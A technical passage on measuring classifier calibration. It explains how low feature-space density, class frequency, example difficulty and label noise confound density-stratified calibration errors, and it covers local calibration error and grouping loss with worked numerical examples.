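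Unsigned measures need more data. In the simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, detecting a calibration error of 2% took over 10,000 inputs, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. PIECE with 150 cells and an average $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ of 0.3 would need about 86,000 test inputs to bring the noise floor down to 1 percentage point.

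## Telling low density from rare classes and hard examples

Suppose a model is overconfident by 7 points in the sparse half of a test set and by 3 points in the dense half, and the difference is much larger than sampling noise. Sparseness itself may not be the cause, because inputs end up in sparse regions for several reasons. Some belong to classes with few training examples, some are unusual examples of common classes, and some are photographs too blurred for anyone to identify. Any of these could explain the difference, and they need different fixes.

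### Class frequency and density within a class

The density around an input $x$ is a sum over the classes $y$:

$$p(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

$P(y)$ is the frequency of class $y$, and $p(x \mid y)$ is the density of that class's examples around $x$. Where classes hardly overlap, one class contributes most of the density at $x$, so the density is roughly $P(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ for that class.

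A class's frequency can vary while the density of its region stays fixed, and vice versa. Suppose dogs make up 90% of a photo collection and spread evenly over an area of 90 units in a two-dimensional feature space. Zebras, which look much alike, make up 2% and fill an area of 0.5. The density is 0.9/90 = 0.01 among the dogs and 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 among the zebras. Zebras are 45 times rarer, but a typical zebra lies in a region four times as dense.

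The width of a class affects its density more as the number of dimensions $d$ grows, because halving the width multiplies the density by $2^d$. The 2017 dataset built from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post photographs of wildlife, has 9 training images of its rarest species and 3,919 of its most common, a ratio of 435 (Van Horn, Cole and colleagues, 2021, *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections*). In ten dimensions, the rarest species would be as dense as the most common one if its cluster were 1.8 times narrower.

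Classes also contain subgroups of different sizes. If 1% of the 1,000 images in a common class show dogs in raincoats, the network has ten such images to learn from, as many as it has for a rare class with only ten images. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, trace this idea to Holte and colleagues, who observed that small clusters within a class are harder to learn than large ones. Jo and Japkowicz later argued that rare classes are hard to learn because their examples break up into such small clusters. If they are right, low class frequency hurts learning by lowering density, so the two aren't really competing explanations. Pukowski and Osmani consider it an open question how much imbalance within classes matters.

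### What each score includes

The scores in use differ in how they treat the two factors.

| Score | Class frequency | Density within the class |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance, all classes pooled | included, if the reference set reflects it | included |
| Atypicality, from a Gaussian cloud per class | left out of the formula, but affects the fit | included |
| Class atypicality, $-\log P(y)$ | the only ingredient | left out |

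The effect on the fit can be large. If the examples of a class follow a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions and the centre is estimated from $n$ of them, the squared distance from a new example to that centre averages $d(1+1/n)$, in the units of the Gaussian score. With 50 dimensions and many training examples, the average is about 50, with a standard deviation of 10. With five training examples, it is 60. An average member of the rare class would therefore look more unusual than about five-sixths of the members of a common class, unless another class's centre was closer. Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, also call Gaussian fits unreliable for the rarest classes in a dataset, usually called "tail" classes, as opposed to the most common, or "head", classes.

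Yuksekgonul and colleagues form their strata by class atypicality when the training data is imbalanced, so they report two kinds of result under the name of atypicality. On ImageNet, where they split the test images by input atypicality, the ECE of a ResNet-50 network rises from 0.021 in the most typical fifth to 0.078 in the least typical. On ImageNet-LT, where they split by class frequency, the ECE of a related network rises from 0.019 to 0.324. The larger rise on ImageNet-LT is not evidence that density matters more there, because the split does not measure density within classes. The paper's tables confirm this, since on the long-tailed datasets the errors before recalibration are identical under the Gaussian score and under neighbour distance, as they must be if class counts alone determine the strata.

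Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove that logistic regression is overconfident in a model with two equally common classes and Gaussian inputs, and that the overconfidence grows with each more atypical stratum of inputs. This is good evidence that low density can go with overconfidence without any class imbalance. However, the theorem doesn't hold confidence fixed, and inputs far from the centre of that model also tend to get more extreme probabilities.

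### How the number of neighbours lets frequency in

If a small reference set holds only $m < K$ examples of an input's class, at least $K-m$ of the input's $K$ neighbours must come from other classes. Suppose examples of the same class lie at distance 1 from the input and the nearest examples of other classes lie at distance 3. With $K = 10$, the neighbour distance depends on $m$ as follows.

| Reference examples of the class | Neighbour distance |
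|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1.0 |
| 5 | (5 × 1 + 5 × 3) / 10 = 2.0 |
| 2 | (2 × 1 + 8 × 3) / 10 = 2.6 |

All three inputs are equally typical of their classes. The differences come only from the number of examples in the reference set.

Xiong and colleagues tested their method on the 2021 iNaturalist dataset, using 50,000 held-out images for calibration and 50,000 for testing. According to Van Horn and colleagues, the held-out set has 100,000 images, ten for each of 10,000 species. Each test image therefore has nine others of its species, and on average half of them, or 4.5, are among the calibration images, which form the reference set. With $K = 10$, more than half of a test image's neighbours must therefore, on average, belong to other species.

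In that test, neighbour distance depends heavily on whether a species has look-alikes. A warbler that resembles twenty other warblers will have close neighbours, while a species with a unique appearance will have distant ones, even though it is probably easier to identify. A smaller $K$ would reduce the problem. Searching among the training images, of which there are at least 152 per species, would also help, although a network places its training images differently from new ones.

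### Whether low-proximity inputs are tail classes

Xiong and colleagues describe iNaturalist 2021 as a long-tailed dataset and equate its low-proximity inputs with tail classes, but the class counts don't support this. Volunteers photograph some species far more than others, and half of the observations in one year were of 1% of the species seen. However, Van Horn and colleagues kept only the 10,000 most observed species and capped each at 300 training images, and they write that they have "effectively removed the long tail". Each species has between 152 and 300 training images, with an average of 267. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) gives the usual cut-offs in this field: more than 100 training images for the head, 20 to 100 for the middle and fewer than 20 for the tail. By that standard, every species in iNaturalist 2021 belongs to the head.

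Another problem is that the reference set comes from a held-out set with ten images of every species, so it contains no direct record of how many training images each species had. Even if it did reflect the training counts, a twofold difference in those counts would change neighbour distances by only about 7% in ten dimensions.

ImageNet-LT is a better case for the tail-class reading because its training classes differ greatly in size, but its reference set also reflects training frequency poorly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the ImageNet-LT validation and test sets have equal numbers of images from each class, and Xiong and colleagues use 5,000 held-out images for its 1,000 classes, or about five per class. Training frequency can still affect proximity through the features, if the network spreads out or displaces classes with few training images. The rank correlation between each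 class's training count and the average proximity of its test images would test this directly. Without that test, it is safer to describe images as having low proximity than as belonging to tail classes.

### A difference that density did not cause

Suppose a model is overconfident by 2 points on common classes and 12 points on rare ones, at every density. Rare classes make up 10% of the dense stratum and 50% of the sparse one.

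| Stratum | Common classes | Rare classes | Signed gap of the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 90%, gap 2 | 10%, gap 12 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 |
| Sparse | 50%, gap 2 | 50%, gap 12 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 |

Moving an input from a dense to a sparse region without changing its class would not change its expected error. The sparse stratum still has more than twice the error of the dense one, and with enough data the difference will be statistically significant on any test.

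To separate the two influences, one can split the difference between the strata into a part within frequency groups and a part due to their mix. Let $w$ be the share of a frequency group $f$ in a stratum and $g$ its signed gap there, let S and D stand for sparse and dense, and let a bar mark the average of the two strata. Then

$$g_S - g_D = \sum_f \bar{w}_f\,(g_{S,f}-g_{D,f}) \;+\; \sum_f \bar{g}_f\,(w_{S,f}-w_{D,f})$$

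In the example, the first sum is zero. The second is 2 × (0.5 − 0.9) + 12 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4, which is the whole difference.

Class frequency can also hide an effect of density. Suppose common classes have a calibration gap of 2 points in dense regions and 6 in sparse ones, and rare classes have gaps of 12 and 16, so sparseness adds 4 points to both. If the rare classes form tight clusters, as the zebras do, they might make up 50% of the dense stratum and 10% of the sparse one. The overall gap is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 in the dense stratum and 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 16 = 7 in the sparse one, so density appears not to matter.

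### True class or predicted class

To compare common and rare classes, one can group test inputs by their true class or by the class the model predicts. Grouping by true class is misleading, as it was for the clinical models described earlier. For example, suppose 100 inputs look alike, 90 from a common class and 10 from a rare one, and the model predicts the common class for all of them with confidence 0.9. It is right 90 times, so it is perfectly calibrated on these inputs. But if we group them by true class, the model appears underconfident by 0.1 on the common class and overconfident by 0.9 on the rare one.

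This problem appears to affect the class frequency results of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who attribute overconfidence on samples from rare classes to the model's tendency to assign too much probability to common classes. That explanation implies that they grouped samples by true class. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated on data with the class mix of its training set could show some of the same pattern.

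The test sets are also balanced while the training sets are not, and this alone creates overconfidence. If the 100 look-alikes are equally typical of both classes, a confidence of 0.9 is correct for data with a 90:10 mix, but the same prediction is right only half the time in a balanced test set. Chen and Su study this setting but assume that the probability of a class given the input is the same in the long-tailed and balanced data. In the example, that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the assumption fails wherever classes overlap.

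The difference between grouping samples by true class and by predicted class probably explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Yuksekgonul and colleagues find more overconfidence on samples from rare classes, while Chen and Su describe models as more overconfident towards head (common) classes. If a model confidently labels a rare bird a sparrow, grouping by true class counts the error against the rare class, while grouping by predicted class counts it against the sparrow class. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) measures such errors with a "False Head Rate", the share of tail-class inputs that a model assigns to a head class.

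For a calibration test, grouping examples by predicted class is better than grouping them by correct class, because the user knows the predicted class when deciding whether to trust the answer. A calibrated model need not stay calibrated within groups that depend on the correct label.

### Separating density from frequency

The simplest remedy is to sort the inputs within each predicted class by neighbour distance and assign the farther half to the sparse stratum. Both strata then have the same mix of predicted classes. In the example with gaps of 2 and 12 points, each stratum would contain 30% rare-class predictions and have a signed gap of 5 points, so the spurious difference would vanish. However, "sparse" then means "unusual for its predicted class", and the ranking is very rough for classes with only a handful of test inputs.

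Another option is to divide the inputs by both density and class frequency, for instance with the head, middle and tail cut-offs given above, and report the signed gap in every cell. This shows both effects but needs a lot of data. If each stratum in the example has 1,000 inputs, the dense stratum has only 100 from rare classes. At an accuracy of 0.7, the difference between the dense and sparse gaps for rare classes has a standard error of 5 points, so only a difference of about 14 points or more would be reliably detectable. For the common classes, with 900 dense and 500 sparse inputs and an accuracy of 0.9, a difference of about 5 points would be detectable.

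The bias index of Xiong and colleagues pairs dense and sparse inputs of similar confidence, and one could also require each pair to share a predicted class. Their comparison of 504 models used ImageNet, which they classify as balanced, so class frequency is unlikely to explain the result. Differences in difficulty between classes still could, because some classes may lie mostly in sparse regions. Matching on predicted class would test this.

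A regression uses every input. With $c$ for confidence, $r$ for the rank of the neighbour distance, and $n_{\hat y}$ for the training count of the predicted class, one can fit

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{c}{1-c} + \gamma\, r + \delta \log n_{\hat{y}}$$

For a perfectly calibrated model, $\beta$ is 1 and the other coefficients are 0. If $\gamma$ is negative, answers on sparse inputs are less accurate than answers on dense ones with the same confidence and class frequency. The estimate of $\gamma$ relies on the assumption that the relationships are linear, and it becomes imprecise if nearly all rare-class inputs are sparse.

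*Predicted Class Correction* (2026), which studies methods that return sets of candidate answers, points out a problem with regressions on class size. In a long-tailed dataset, classes with few training examples usually have few calibration examples too, so their measured errors are noisy. The regression cannot separate a poor description of the class from a poor measurement of the error. Held-out sets with equal numbers from each class avoid this noise, but their neighbour distances no longer reflect class frequency, so the analyst has to take class counts from the training data.

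An experiment would separate these effects most clearly. Van Horn and colleagues note that iNaturalist 2021 has enough images per species for researchers to recreate a long tail by removing some. One could pick half of the species at random, cut each to 20 training images, retrain the network and compare its calibration on the two halves. Because the choice is random, the rare species should be no harder or more varied than the others to begin with. Comparing dense and sparse inputs within each half would then show how density affects calibration apart from class rarity.

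### Calibration after long-tailed training

Several studies confirm that training on long-tailed data harms calibration, though most of them don't measure density. *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2021) found that models trained on long-tailed data were more miscalibrated and overconfident than those trained on balanced data. Chen and Su observed heavier overconfidence on a balanced test set than on a long-tailed validation set, and some of that overconfidence remained after they fitted a temperature on the validation data. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) compared recalibration methods on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Most of the methods did much worse as the ratio between the largest and smallest class rose from 10 to 100. The paper attributes the miscalibration to "dense confidence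 regions" where head-class predictions dominate, but "dense" here refers to crowded parts of the confidence scale, not of the feature space.

A low calibration error can also come from uninformative predictions, as when a forecaster gives the same chance of rain every day. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) trained classifiers on a synthetic ten-class dataset with a 30:1 imbalance. With the standard training objective, accuracy on a balanced test set was about 0.16, compared with 0.10 for guessing. ECE was small, which the paper attributes to the predictions being close to uniform.

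Theoretical work describes a more drastic effect of class frequency on the network itself. When classes are equally large, long training tends to pull the features of each class into a single point, with equal angles between the points of different classes. This is called neural collapse. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) studied a simplified network whose features can take any values and found that class imbalance breaks this symmetry. When the ratio of common to rare class sizes passes some threshold, the output layer's weight vectors for all the rare classes become identical, so the network gives those classes equal probabilities on any input. The paper calls this minority collapse.

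The threshold for collapse depends on regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights or features small during training. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) predicts collapse once the penalty's strength exceeds $\sqrt{n_B}/N$, where $n_B$ is the number of examples in each rare class and $N$ is the total number of examples. For five classes of 500 examples and five of 100, this is 1/300, and collapse began at 0.0033 in the paper's experiments, so a fivefold imbalance can be enough. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) derives an exact threshold for a related model and shows that a strong enough penalty makes the common classes collapse too. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) finds no minority collapse when the penalty is small.

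It is unclear how often real networks come close to this state. *Predicted Class Correction* examined output-layer weights in models trained on naturally long-tailed data. Classes with less data had weight vectors farther from the average vector, and this relationship was strong on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs. If the many rare classes had merged, the average would have been close to their weight vectors, so this is some evidence against full collapse in those models.

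Even a partial merger of the features would complicate a split by density. Images from different rare classes would become close neighbours, so they would appear to lie in denser regions than their small numbers suggest. Because rarity increases the distance between neighbours and merging reduces it, the net effect has to be measured for each model.

### Hard examples, wrong labels and poor photographs

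Classes can differ greatly in difficulty even when they are equally common. Pukowski and Osmani trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images in every class. The networks recognised 95% of the motorcycles but only 51% of the boys. *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* (2024) found that hard examples were unevenly distributed over the classes of three balanced sets of small greyscale images. The number of hard examples in a class had a correlation of over 0.9 with the class's error rate, which is unsurprising because hard examples are largely the ones that networks get wrong.

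The iNaturalist data has the same pattern. In Van Horn and colleagues' test, a ResNet-50 correctly identified 81% of insects and 53% of amphibians, although the amphibian species had slightly more training images on average (272 versus 263). Van Horn and colleagues doubt that insects are inherently easier to identify. They suggest that close-up photographs of insects may be easier to take, or that amphibian species may vary more in appearance.

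Difficulty alone doesn't cause miscalibration, because a model can assign low confidence to hard inputs. It becomes a confounder when confidence doesn't fall with accuracy. For example, an ambiguous image between two classes may have distant neighbours, and the model may also be overconfident on it. The cause of the miscalibration would then be ambiguity, and more training images of the same kind wouldn't settle which class is correct.

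Wrong labels in the test set can create a gap between strata even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 everywhere and is right 90% of the time in both strata. If 2% of the labels are wrong in the dense stratum and 12% in the sparse one, and the model's answers never match a wrong label, its measured accuracy is 0.88 in the dense stratum and 0.79 in the sparse one, so it appears 9 points more overconfident in the sparse stratum. Labels could easily be worse in sparse regions, because unusual photographs are harder for people too. In iNaturalist, the labels come from a vote among volunteers, and Van Horn and colleagues cite a small informal check in which they agreed with an expert about 85% of the time.

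Some iNaturalist photographs show only a footprint, a nest or tooth marks on a tree. Others show a bee on a flower, where either species would be a fair answer but only one counts as right. The animal may also be tiny, and in the 2017 dataset half of the birds filled less than 7% of the picture. Such images may well have distant neighbours even when their species is well photographed, so a stratum of low-proximity images can mix rare appearances with poor pictures.

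Controlling for difficulty requires a measure that doesn't use the test label. Many standard measures do, such as the model's probability for the correct class, or the margin between that class and the highest-scoring other class. If test inputs are grouped by such a measure, even a calibrated model will look overconfident on the hard ones, for the same reason as when inputs are grouped by true class. Better options include image blur, object size, and disagreement between independently trained networks. One can also compute each class's average difficulty on the training data and look it up by predicted class. To check for label errors, experts can relabel a few hundred random inputs from each stratum.

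### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Someone who only wants a warning that an answer may be unreliable doesn't need to know the cause. If low proximity goes with overconfidence because rare classes are sparse, it is still a useful signal. But it can fail when the class mix changes, for instance when people start using a wildlife app in a country where the formerly rare species are common.

The cause of the error matters more to someone who wants to fix the model. If the error follows class frequency, the training objective can give rare classes more weight. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, prove that averaging the loss within each class before averaging over classes restores the symmetric arrangement of features at the minimum of the loss, however unequal the class sizes. The theorem describes an idealised optimum and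 doesn't guarantee calibrated confidences on new data. For an existing model, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) fits a separate temperature for each predicted class, and *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) adjusts the temperature using class frequency.

These remedies do little for unusual members of common classes. When Pukowski and Osmani gave hard classes more training examples in balanced datasets, duplicating existing images or interpolating between them had a negligible effect. On CIFAR-100, adding new images from a generative model narrowed the gap between easy and hard classes from 16.5 to 13.8 points of recall (the share of a class that the model recognises). Choosing the hardest generated images instead of random ones nearly doubled the improvement. They measured accuracy, not calibration,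 but the result suggests that adding new examples helps sparse regions more than giving old ones extra weight.

A correction for the wrong cause can make the measurements look perfect. In the example where the gap is 2 points for common classes and 12 for rare ones, subtracting those amounts from confidence according to the predicted class would remove the error everywhere. A correction by density would lower confidence by 3 points in the dense stratum and 7 in the sparse one. Both strata would then have a signed gap of zero, but in the sparse stratum the model would be underconfident by 5 points on common classes and overconfident by 5 on rare ones.

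## When inputs of equal density are miscalibrated in opposite directions

A density score reduces a position in feature space, which may have thousands of coordinates, to a single number. Regions that are far apart can therefore have the same density, and a model can err in opposite directions in them. For example, photographs of dogs in raincoats and pencil sketches of dogs may have equally distant neighbours and fall in the same sparse stratum. If the model is overconfident on the photographs and underconfident on the sketches, the two errors can cancel within that stratum, just as sparse and dense errors can cancel in ordinary ECE.

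### Six regions

*Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, by Barbera, Perini and colleagues, uses a two-class model to illustrate the problem. The model's inputs fall into six regions, and every input in a region gets the same predicted probability of being positive. The last three columns convert the example into confidence and accuracy.

| Region | Density | Predicted probability | True frequency | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
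|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.075 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.075 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.075 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| E | 0.075 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| F | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The paper doesn't give the sizes of the regions, but their density figures add up to 1, so suppose each figure is also the region's share of the inputs. Regions B and C have the same density and the same prediction, so they share a cell, and its average frequency is 0.6, exactly as predicted. The errors in D and E cancel in the same way. A table by density would show a model that is underconfident by 0.05 in the dense regions and perfectly calibrated in the sparse ones, although it is off by 0.05 everywhere. ECE and PIECE are both 0.035, so comparing them doesn't reveal the cancellation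 either. Even if the frequencies in B and C were 0.4 and 0.8, their cell would still average 0.6.

Barbera and colleagues suggest that narrower bins could reduce the problem, though they would require more data. This works only when the regions differ at least slightly in density or confidence. B and C have exactly the same density and confidence, so no subdivision by those two scores can separate them.

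A short calculation shows why a single confidence can't suit both regions. Let two inputs have confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$ and true probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ of being answered correctly. By the triangle inequality,

$$|c_1-q_1| + |c_2-q_2| \;\ge\; |q_1-q_2| - |c_1-c_2|$$

If the confidences are equal, the two errors add up to at least the difference between the true probabilities, which is 0.10 for B and C. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) derives a similar bound for a training method that pushes neighbouring inputs towards similar predictions. The bound therefore also applies to nearby inputs whose true probabilities differ.

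### Local calibration error

The obvious remedy is to compare each input with others in the same place instead of others at the same density. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, define a local calibration error (LCE) for an input $x$:

$$\text{LCE}(x) = \Bigl|\sum_i w_i\,(c_i - a_i)\Bigr|, \qquad w_i = \frac{k_\gamma(x, x_i)}{\sum_j k_\gamma(x, x_j)}$$

Both sums run over the test inputs in the same confidence bin as $x$. As before, $c_i$ is the confidence of input $x_i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise. The kernel $k_\gamma(x, x_i)$ is a weight that shrinks as $x_i$ gets farther from $x$, and $w_i$ is that weight as a share of the total. LCE is the absolute value of the signed gap around $x$, with nearby inputs counting most.

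Luo and colleagues use 15 confidence bins of equal width and a kernel, called Laplacian, that falls exponentially with distance:

$$k_\gamma(x,x') = e^{-\Delta/\gamma}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d}\bigl|\phi_m(x)-\phi_m(x')\bigr|$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of the $d$ features of $x$, and $\phi_m(x)$ is the $m$-th feature. $\Delta$ is the average difference per feature, and the bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $\Delta$ grows. An input with $\Delta = \gamma$ gets a weight of 0.37, and one with $\Delta = 3\gamma$ gets 0.05.

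In the six-region example, take an input in B, give other B inputs a weight of 1, and suppose D and E are too far away to matter. If the average difference between B and C is three times $\gamma$, C inputs get a weight of about 0.05, and LCE is 0.05 × (1 − 0.05)/(1 + 0.05), or 0.045, close to the true error of 0.05. If the difference equals $\gamma$, LCE drops to 0.023. As $\gamma$ grows, all weights approach 1 and LCE approaches the ordinary gap of the confidence bin. As $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero, only the input itself has any weight, and LCE approaches the difference between its confidence and its outcome, 0 or 1.

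For images, Luo and colleagues take the features from a separate network, Inception-v3, so the neighbourhoods don't depend on the model under test. They then reduce the 2,048 features to 50 with principal component analysis, or to two or three with t-SNE, a method for drawing maps of high-dimensional data. Because t-SNE tends to even out differences in density, an image that is isolated among the original features may appear to have close neighbours on the map.

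Their main evidence comes from a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. The confidence bin with the smallest calibration error had a gap of 0.0061, but LCE averaged 0.0411 over its images. Luo and colleagues conclude that overconfident and underconfident predictions cluster in different places. This is plausible, but LCE is an absolute value, so noise alone makes it positive too. If a typical neighbourhood had an effective sample size of only 94 images at an accuracy of 0.5, or 34 at an accuracy of 0.9, a perfectly calibrated model would also average about 0.041. Simulating results from the model's confidences, as for PIECE, would show how much of the 0.0411 is noise.

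In the bin with the largest error, average LCE was 0.0629, lower than the bin's gap of 0.0746. This can happen because an input near the edge of a dense cluster gets little weight in its neighbours' averages, so the inputs don't all count equally in the overall figure. PIECE can't fall below ECE when both use the same confidence bins.

### Several classes and the worst neighbourhood

LCE as Luo and colleagues define it concerns only the top answer. Barbera and colleagues extend it to all the class probabilities. Let $\hat{p}_j$ be the list of probabilities for input $x_j$, and let $y_j$ be a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With $J$ classes and $n$ inputs,

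$$\text{LCE} = \frac{1}{J}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\sum_{i\in B_b}\left\|\frac{\sum_{j\in B_b}(\hat{p}_j-y_j)\,k_\gamma(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_{j\in B_b}k_\gamma(x_i,x_j)}\right\|_1$$

The fraction is a list of local gaps, one per class. The formula averages their absolute values over the classes, then over all inputs in all bins $B_b$. If the kernel keeps the six regions apart, this LCE is 0.05.

The maximum local calibration error (MLCE) is the largest local error of any input. It suits someone who wants a guarantee for every region, but the largest of thousands of noisy estimates is usually a very noisy one. On TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images in eight classes, the model with the lowest average LCE in Barbera and colleagues' comparison had an LCE of 0.014, computed class by class, and an MLCE of 0.73.

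MLCE still seems to carry some information about calibration within real groups. Luo and colleagues trained many models on data about neighbourhoods, offenders and faces, and measured the largest error of any confidence bin within groups defined by race or hair. This error had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.80 with MLCE, but only −0.20 to 0.10 with ECE. Part of MLCE's advantage probably comes from the fact that it and the group error are both maximums. The largest error of any confidence bin over the whole test set is also a maximum, and it had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.44 with the group error even though it ignores location.

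### Why the estimate is weakest in sparse regions

Choosing the width of the kernel involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of neighbours for a density score: a narrow kernel is noisy, and a wide one mixes different regions. Barbera and colleagues make this precise. Suppose the model's probabilities are everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the local class frequencies, estimated with the same kernel on a separate and arbitrarily large dataset. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

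$$\text{LCE} \;\le\; \varepsilon \;+\; \frac{2}{n}\sum_i\sqrt{\frac{\log(2nJ/\delta)}{2\,n_i^{\text{eff}}}} \;+\; \frac{L}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,\|\phi(x_j)-\phi(x_i)\|_1\Bigr]$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the share of the total weight around $x_i$ that goes to $x_j$, and $j$ runs over the inputs in the same bin as $x_i$. The number $L$ limits how fast the model's probabilities can change as the features change.

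The first term is the actual miscalibration. The second is sampling noise, and it depends on the effective sample size

$$n_i^{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_{ij}^2}$$

If 100 inputs share the weight equally, the effective sample size is 100. If one input has half the weight and ten others have a twentieth each, it is only 3.6, although the average includes 11 inputs. The third term, the bias, is $L$ times the weighted distance from each input to its neighbours, because distant neighbours may have quite different predictions.

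In a sparse region, a kernel of fixed width covers few inputs, so the noise is large. Widening the kernel to include more inputs reduces the noise but increases the distances in the bias term. These are largely the same distances that make the region sparse, so no choice of bandwidth avoids the problem. More data shortens the distances, but slowly when there are many dimensions.

The bound is better for showing the trade-off than for predicting actual errors. With 10,000 inputs, ten classes and $\delta$ at 5%, the noise term is 0.55 for an effective sample size of 100, far above most calibration errors worth measuring.

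The extreme case is an input with no close neighbours. The LCE formula counts an input among its own neighbours, so an isolated input receives nearly all the weight. If its confidence is 0.9, LCE is 0.1 when the answer is right and 0.9 when it is wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model, LCE then averages 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A map of LCE can therefore show high errors in sparse regions even when the model is calibrated there. Leaving the input out doesn't solve the problem, because the next nearest input then gets most of the weight.

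Kernel averages are also biased near the edge of the data, as Barbera and colleagues acknowledge. If accuracy falls steadily towards the edge, all the neighbours of an input at the edge lie farther in, where the model is more accurate. The average therefore overestimates local accuracy and understates the model's overconfidence.

Luo and colleagues prove that LCE is accurate to within $\tau$ at every input, with high probability, once the number of inputs reaches about $d/(\alpha^4\tau^2)$, apart from logarithmic factors. The term $\alpha$ is a lower limit on the average kernel weight around any input, counting only inputs in its confidence bin. The number of inputs the theorem calls for therefore depends on the most isolated input, and halving $\alpha$ multiplies that number by 16. Fewer inputs may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives only a sufficient number.

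### What local calibration implies for density strata

A model that is calibrated at every location is also calibrated at every density, because a density stratum is a collection of locations. Barbera and colleagues turn this into a bound for two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ with similar confidence but different proximity. For any one class, let freq be the share of a group that belongs to the class and conf the average probability that the model gives it. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

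$$|\text{freq}(S_1)-\text{freq}(S_2)| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4J/\delta)}{\min(|S_1|,|S_2|)}} + |\text{conf}(S_1)-\text{conf}(S_2)|$$

The paper states the bound for the sum of the differences over all classes, but its proof controls the sampling error one class at a time, so the single-class version is safer.

The term $2\varepsilon$ allows for a local error of $\varepsilon$ in each group, possibly in opposite directions. The square-root term accounts for sampling noise, which depends mostly on the smaller group. The last term covers any remaining difference in the predictions, since a bin of similar confidences still has some width. With two classes, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a difference in predictions of 0.02 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.26 for groups of 250 inputs and 0.08 for groups of 25,000. As the data grows and the bins shrink, the bound approaches $2\varepsilon$.

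A difference between dense and sparse inputs that exceeds this bound is therefore evidence against local calibration. A smaller difference does not establish local calibration. In the six-region model, the sparse cells show no error when pooled, although each has a local error of 0.05. A gap in a density stratum proves that the model is miscalibrated somewhere in it, but errors can also cancel within a stratum and leave no gap.

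### Grouping loss

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) measures the grouping loss, which is how much the true probabilities vary among inputs with the same confidence. In the paper's example, a calibrated model gives each patient in a group a 60% chance of cancer, but it could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do.

Let $C$ be the confidence, $A$ the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), $R$ the accuracy among all inputs with confidence $C$, and $Q$ the true probability that the model is right on the particular input. The mean squared error of the confidence then splits into three parts:

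$$\mathbb{E}[(C-A)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-R)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(R-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Q-A)^2]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

In the six-region example, the calibration loss comes from the dense regions (0.7 × 0.05² = 0.00175) and the grouping loss comes from the sparse ones (0.3 × 0.05² = 0.00075). The irreducible part is 0.1045, much larger than either loss, so the total squared error is a poor measure of both.

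We cannot observe $Q$ for a single input, but we can estimate its average over a region. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the inputs at each confidence level into regions of feature space and measure how much accuracy varies between them. By the law of total variance, this gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because it leaves out variation within the regions. To make the bound as high as possible, they choose the regions with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the inputs at a value of one feature. They fit the tree on half the data and measure accuracy in its regions on the other half.

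Their estimator also subtracts the variation that chance would produce. Suppose the measuring half has 300 inputs with confidence 0.6, and a tree splits them into 150 with an accuracy of 0.55 and 150 with an accuracy of 0.65. The raw estimate is 0.05², or 0.0025. Subtracting the correction of about 0.0008 leaves 0.0017. A second correction accounts for the width of the confidence bins. If a bin contains confidences of both 0.55 and 0.95, accuracy will vary within it even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

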